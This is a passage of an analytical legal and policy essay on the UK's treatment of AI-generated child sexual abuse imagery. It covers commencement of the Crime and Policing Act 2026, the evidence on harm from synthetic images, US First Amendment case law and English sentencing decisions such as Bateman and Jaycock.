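Only some provisions of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 took effect on 29 June 2026, as the law firm DWF pointed out in a note on the Act that July. Lawyers' early summaries had suggested that everything would start together. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders*, published in May 2026, stated that the Act would take effect on 29 June.

Section 255 of the 2026 Act lists provisions that start automatically two months after Royal Assent, including the testing power. The offences on image-generators and guides are not listed, so they need separate regulations or orders to come into force. On 25 August 2026 the government's legislation website still marked these offences as "prospective", meaning not in force.

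| Sections | Subject | Who decides when it starts | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | Image-generators, England and Wales | Secretary of State | Not in force |
| 73 | Image-generators, Northern Ireland | Department of Justice in Northern Ireland | Not in force |
| 74 | Image-generators, Scotland | Scottish Ministers | Not in force |
| 75 | Guides, England, Wales and Northern Ireland | Secretary of State | Not in force |
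| 76 | Guides, Scotland | Scottish Ministers | Not in force |
| 99 | Nudify tools | Secretary of State | In force since 29 June |
| 111–112 | Power to authorise testing | Automatic | In force since 29 June |

Three different authorities control when the offences take effect, so the same model could become illegal to possess in England months before it does in Scotland or Northern Ireland. Until section 72 takes effect, the IWF has much the same partial legal routes against a fine-tuned model as it had in 2023. The new offences will not apply to possession that ended before they took effect, but anyone who still has a model or guide on the start date will be committing an offence from then on, unless a defence applies.

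## Harm when no real child was abused to make the image

Neither the 1978 Act nor the 2009 Act requires prosecutors to show that anyone harmed a child to make an image. The IWF supports that position, so it has to answer the claim that wholly synthetic images are harmless.

The objection has two parts. The first is that a photograph of abuse is criminal largely because a child suffered when someone took it and suffers again when others share it, while a wholly synthetic image involves no such child. If its maker keeps it on a computer at home, it is hard to name a person who is wronged. The second is that some people will look for sexual images of children whatever the penalty, and it might be better for them to look at a fabricated image than at a record of real abuse, particularly if it kept them from approaching a child.

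Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, found few outright defences of this view in peer-reviewed work, though popular science articles and online forums discuss it. They also report anecdotally that some people in technology companies give sexual images of fictional minors a lower priority.

### Four kinds of image

The objection is much stronger against some AI images than others, depending on how the image is connected to a real child:

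- A known-victim image shows a child, or an adult survivor as a child, whose recorded abuse already circulates.
- An image based on an innocent photograph shows a real child whom nobody need have abused.
- An image from an abuse-trained model shows no identifiable child, but the model learned partly from pictures of real abuse.
- An image from a clean model shows no identifiable child, and the training data contained no abuse images.

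The first part of the objection does not hold for images of known victims or images based on innocent photographs. Both kinds show a real child who did not agree to this use of their likeness and can be humiliated by it.

It is hard to separate models trained on abuse images from those that were not. According to Ó Ciardha and colleagues, an investigation in 2023 found links to abuse images in a widely used dataset of five billion captioned pictures. Its publisher later removed them, but developers had already trained models on earlier versions. A model trained on billions of images, a few of them illegal, differs from one fine-tuned only on illegal images, and users will seldom know what the training data contained.

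An AI-generated image that doesn't seem to show a real child may still do so. If it is a near-copy of an abuse photograph, it is in effect an image of a known victim. In 2023 the IWF cited research in which large image models produced near-copies of some of their training pictures. The IWF thought further study was needed to establish whether anyone could recover training images from a small fine-tuned model.

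Even if the generated image contains no likeness of the children in the training images, those children still seem to have been wronged, because someone used the record of their abuse to produce more sexual imagery. Whoever trained or supplied the model is most responsible for that wrong, and the 2026 Act's offence on image-generators is the more natural response to it. The wrong is a weak reason to punish a user who knew nothing about the training data.

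### How far the IWF's arguments reach

| Argument | Known victim | Innocent photograph | Abuse-trained model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to a real child through the image | Yes | Yes | Only through the training data | No |
| Wasted investigative effort | If realistic | If realistic | If realistic | If realistic |
| Encouragement of offending | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
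| Normalisation | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The case for harm to identifiable children is strong. The IWF says that AI images made up 1 per cent of the abuse images it recorded in 2025 but that their impact "can be just as harmful". It says this is because people often train models on images of real victims and because new images of well-known victims keep appearing. It then describes lasting harm to "those children depicted", so on the IWF's own account the comparison of harm does not extend to images from clean models.

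Ó Ciardha and colleagues say it is too early to know whether AI images cause a distinct pattern of trauma. They expect the known effects of circulating abuse images, including post-traumatic stress, shame and self-blame, to persist when the material is multiplied or altered. Other evidence concerns children who had not previously been abused. In a survey by Thorn, an American child-safety charity, 84 per cent of teenagers and young adults said that deepfake nudes harm the person shown. Blackmailers also use fabricated images, which featured in threats in 11 per cent of the reports of financial sexual extortion where Thorn and the US clearing house for such reports could identify the tactics.

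Wasted investigative effort is a less obvious harm. The IWF warned in 2023 that police might spend time trying to rescue a child who does not exist when they could be helping a real one. This concern applies even to clean-model images, and it does not depend on what viewers go on to do. However, it applies only to realistic images, because police would not search for a child in a cartoon, so it cannot support the ban on prohibited images.

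It is plausible that AI images take up police time and delay rescues, but nobody has published an estimate of either. The IWF rates the risk from its own referrals as low, but police also receive reports from technology companies, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that these companies do not always label AI images. Companies have good reason to be cautious, because wrongly labelling a photograph as AI could leave a real child in danger. Software can also remove details that investigators would have used to find the child in a genuine photograph.

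For clean-model images that nobody else sees, the case therefore rests mainly on encouragement and normalisation. In 2023 the IWF claimed only that there was a "clearly conceivable route" from realistic AI images to real abuse images. The normalisation argument is that people who use synthetic images come to see sexual interest in children as acceptable, or at least harmless. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite research suggesting that users of abuse material tend to play down the harm rather than openly endorse abuse, and AI gives them a ready excuse. But they concede that evidence directly linking these beliefs to offending is "scant".

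They also cite a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, in which 40 per cent of UK adults thought AI CSAM was legal or were unsure. This is evidence that people are confused about the law, but not that the images changed anyone's attitudes.

### The Protect Children survey

The IWF's main evidence in 2023 on whether viewing abuse material encourages people to abuse children came from a survey by Protect Children, a Finnish charity. Of the respondents, 44 per cent said viewing the material had made them think about seeking contact with a child, 37 per cent said they had sought direct contact after viewing it, and 52 per cent had feared that viewing it might lead them to commit sexual acts against a child.

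Protect Children ran the survey anonymously on the dark web, inviting people who were searching there for abuse material to take part. Researchers can hardly recruit this group any other way, and anonymity gave respondents less reason to hide what they had done. But they chose whether to answer, and nobody could check their answers. The 37 per cent figure describes only the people who responded, not everyone who views abuse material, still less people who view only synthetic images.

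The survey asked about abuse material in general, not AI images specifically, and it cannot show causation. Someone with a strong sexual interest in children might both view abuse images and seek contact with a child, and would report seeking contact "after" viewing even if the images had made no difference. The 44 per cent figure comes closer to a causal claim, because respondents said the material had prompted the thought. But people are not very reliable judges of what causes their thoughts, and these respondents had some motive to blame the material.

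In a 2022 paper, also based on an anonymous dark web survey, Insoll and colleagues found that people who viewed abuse material more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to have sought contact with children. This pattern would appear if viewing raised the risk of offending, but also if the people most likely to offend viewed the most.

Even if viewing images of real abuse makes people more dangerous, the effect of synthetic images depends on whether they replace the real ones or add to them. The survey did not address this. The IWF has found AI images mixed with photographs of real abuse on the same websites. This is only weak evidence against the idea that users switch completely from one to the other, because a website's contents do not show what its visitors would have looked at otherwise.

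### No evidence of benefit, or evidence of no benefit?

Ó Ciardha and colleagues conclude that the risks of AI CSAM "appear to substantially outweigh any speculative benefit", and that anyone who calls it harmless, or less harmful, needs extraordinary evidence. They identify seven kinds of harm:

- the depiction of real children;
- coercion, grooming and extortion;
- normalisation;
- a gateway into offending;
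- the use of AI by young people against their peers;
- obstacles to detection and protection;
- commercial exploitation.

The depiction of real children and abuse between peers need an identifiable child, as does most extortion, although an offender can also use a synthetic image in grooming. The other four harms could apply to clean-model images, but the paper relies heavily on words such as "may" and "risks" when discussing them. Its evidence that AI images act as a gateway includes an IWF account of forum users who hoped the images would draw other people towards real abuse images. This is evidence of what some offenders want, but it doesn't show that AI images have that effect.

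The paper closes by claiming that its case does not depend on speculation about the future. That is fair for children who are depicted, but too strong for clean-model images. Two of its three authors disclose that they have worked on child safety in or alongside the technology industry, and an industry-linked fund supported the work. That background gives them relevant expertise as much as a conflict of interest. The IWF says that its 2026 report draws primarily on its own expertise and only occasionally on outside research, so the two bodies of work are less independent than they look.

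The evidence for substitution is also poor. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite population-level research, such as a 2011 study of the Czech Republic by Diamond and colleagues, which suggests that wider access to pornography, including abuse images, may be associated with lower rates of sexual offending. They rightly say that such natural experiments are hard to interpret, because societies usually change in other ways when pornography becomes easier to obtain.

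There is no good evidence that synthetic images prevent abuse, but this does not show that they fail to prevent it. Showing that would require comparing similar people with and without access to the images, which no one has done for AI images. Such a study would be very hard to do ethically or, in the UK, legally.

The right policy in the meantime depends on who should bear the burden of proof. Ó Ciardha and colleagues put it on those who claim the images are harmless. A liberal critic would put it on the state, which normally needs a positive reason to imprison someone for what they keep at home. The best reply is that wrongly allowing the images would harm children, while wrongly banning them would deprive adults of images with little or no value of their own and send some people to prison for having them. This is a respectable case for precaution, but a weaker basis for a ban than a finding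 that the images cause harm.

### Harm or morality

Moen and Sterri made the fullest philosophical case for the substitution argument in a 2018 handbook chapter, before the current generation of image models. As Ó Ciardha and colleagues summarise it, they argued that computer-generated material may not be inherently harmful if no real child is involved, and that access to it might prevent some real offences. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that AI has made the argument outdated, because users can now tailor images, escalate to more extreme ones and share them widely without supervision, and teenagers have the same tools.

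Most of that reply concerns an open market. Ó Ciardha and colleagues accept that some carefully controlled synthetic material, which they distinguish from AI CSAM, might help certain individuals avoid offending, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. They would want strict research standards and a guarantee that the material neither depicted real children nor came from images of them.

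In a 2002 article on virtual child pornography, Neil Levy found the evidence that it harms actual children inconclusive, but did not think this made it harmless. He argued that it eroticises inequality and so, in a sexist society, contributes to the subordination of women. The argument applies to both clean-model images and cartoons, and does not require proof that a viewer went on to abuse a child. But it would also condemn a good deal of lawful adult pornography.

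Suzanne Ost, a legal scholar, asked in the title of a 2010 article whether criminalising fabricated images is "a matter of harm or morality". The wording of section 62 of the 2009 Act points towards morality, since a jury has to decide whether an image is obscene and need not consider what it might lead anyone to do. If the state may punish possession of something because it is gravely wrong, the argument for the offence does not depend on the Protect Children survey. But the IWF argues from harm, so its case against clean-model images is only as strong as the evidence on encouragement, normalisation and police time.

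### The contrast with the United States

American courts have ruled on these arguments because the First Amendment protects speech, including images. In *Ashcroft v Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that merely appeared to show a child. The government had argued that such images encourage abusers, help them to groom children and make it harder to prosecute people for photographs of real abuse. The Court called the link to actual abuse contingent and indirect, and held that the government could not ban protected speech to make it easier to punish unprotected speech. It also used a version of the substitution argument, reasoning that if fabricated images were indistinguishable from illegal ones, few people would risk prosecution by abusing real children. The ruling left in place a separate ban on altered images of identifiable children, which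 nobody had challenged.

Congress responded with a law aimed at obscene images, which the First Amendment does not protect. But in *Stanley v Georgia* (1969) the Supreme Court had recognised a right to possess obscene material at home, and in *Osborne v Ohio* (1990) it had allowed states to punish home possession of abuse images of actual children. Neither decision settled whether people could be punished for possessing obscene AI images of imaginary children at home.

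*United States v. Anderegg* (2026) concerned a man charged with producing, distributing and possessing realistic AI images and sending some to a child under 16. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the Seventh Circuit unanimously upheld that decision in August 2026. According to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*, the ruling applies only to possession at home of images that do not depict a particular child. Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports that a concurring judge agreed that precedent required the result but wanted new guidance from the Supreme Court. Calvert's *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026) also calls on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

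On PACT's reading, the US constitutional protection covers private possession of images from models trained without abuse imagery. It also covers images from models trained on abuse imagery, unless they reproduce a particular child. In England it is a crime to possess the same images, even at home. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so Parliament never had to prove the causal claims that the US Supreme Court rejected in 2002. The evidence available in 2002 did not meet the standard of justification set by the American rulings, but those rulings do not refute the claims.

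### Sentencing

In 2023 the IWF conceded that a judge might pass a lesser sentence for an AI pseudo-photograph after concluding that no actual child had been harmed. It called the question untested, which was true for AI images, but the Court of Appeal had already given conflicting answers about older kinds of pseudo-photograph.

The sentencing guideline for England and Wales sorts cases by what the image shows, with Category A the most serious, and by whether the offender possessed, distributed or produced it. Neither classification distinguishes photographs from pseudo-photographs. Production includes "the taking or making of any image at source". Simple downloading counts as possession, even though it is "making" under the 1978 Act.

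| Category A images | Starting point | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 6 years | 4–9 years |
| Possession | 1 year | 26 weeks–3 years |

The possession figures come from a table published by the law firm JD Spicer Zeb, and the production figures come from the Public Defender Service's *Sentencing*.

Much therefore depends on whether making a pseudo-photograph counts as production. In *R v Norval* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that combining pictures from other sources should count as possession. The same court reached the opposite conclusion in *R v Bateman* (2020), but nobody had drawn the judges' attention to *Norval*. Bateman had put a real child's face on a lawful image of adults. His lawyers argued that the higher bracket was meant for people who record abuse, citing the principle in *R v Oliver* that seriousness increases with the offender's "proximity to, and responsibility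 for, the original abuse". The court held that turning a lawful image into an unlawful one was production, though it accepted that filming the abuse of an actual child would be much more serious.

*R v Jaycock* (2024), another case about composites, settled the conflict in favour of *Bateman*. According to 5SAH, the court held that making such images should generally count as production, but that judges should consider moving down within the range because it is less culpable and less harmful than photographing real abuse. Jaycock had eight Category A images and three less serious ones. The court upheld his total sentence of three years and ten months, including three years and four months for the Category A offences. If he received the usual one-third reduction for an early guilty plea, the judge started from five years for those offences, one year below the guideline's starting point.

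The IWF's prediction was thus about right, although the reduction is smaller than its wording might suggest. By the reasoning in *Jaycock*, a person who generates a Category A image with AI has presumably produced it, and the sentencing range for production starts at four years, while the range for downloading a photograph of a child's real abuse ends at three. The guideline is meant to punish people close to the original abuse, but it can therefore punish someone who makes an image without any such abuse more severely than someone who downloads a record of it.

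*Norval*, *Bateman* and *Jaycock* all involved real children's faces. The judges in *Jaycock* stressed that the offender had deliberately manipulated and exploited images of children. That would not be true of a clean-model image, so there is a good argument for a larger reduction. Decisions about other offences suggest that the reduction might still be limited. Heart's *Paedophile who used AI in attempt to blackmail children* reports that in a 2024 blackmail case, the Court of Appeal allowed only a "modest reduction" for the fact that the two intended victims did not exist. The Sentencing Council's *Child sexual offences sentencing guidelines published* likewise announced revisions in 2022 after some courts had treated harm as low because no child existed or no sexual activity took place. Those revisions concerned offences such as arranging abuse, where the offender meant to harm a real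 child, whereas someone who knowingly generates a picture of an imaginary child may have no such intention.

The Hugh Nelson case is a poor guide to sentencing for AI images because his sentence also covered other offences. He received 18 years in prison, with a further six on extended licence, for 16 offences (CPS, *Man who used AI technology to create child sexual abuse images jailed*). These included three counts of encouraging the rape of a child under 13 and one of attempting to incite a boy under 16 to engage in a sexual act (Peters, 2024, *Man sentenced for artificial intelligence enabled indecent image offences*). Nelson had also altered photographs of real children that customers supplied. The judge, Martin Walsh, said it was impossible to determine whether anyone had abused a child as a result of the images (ABC News, *British man sentenced to 18 years for using AI*).
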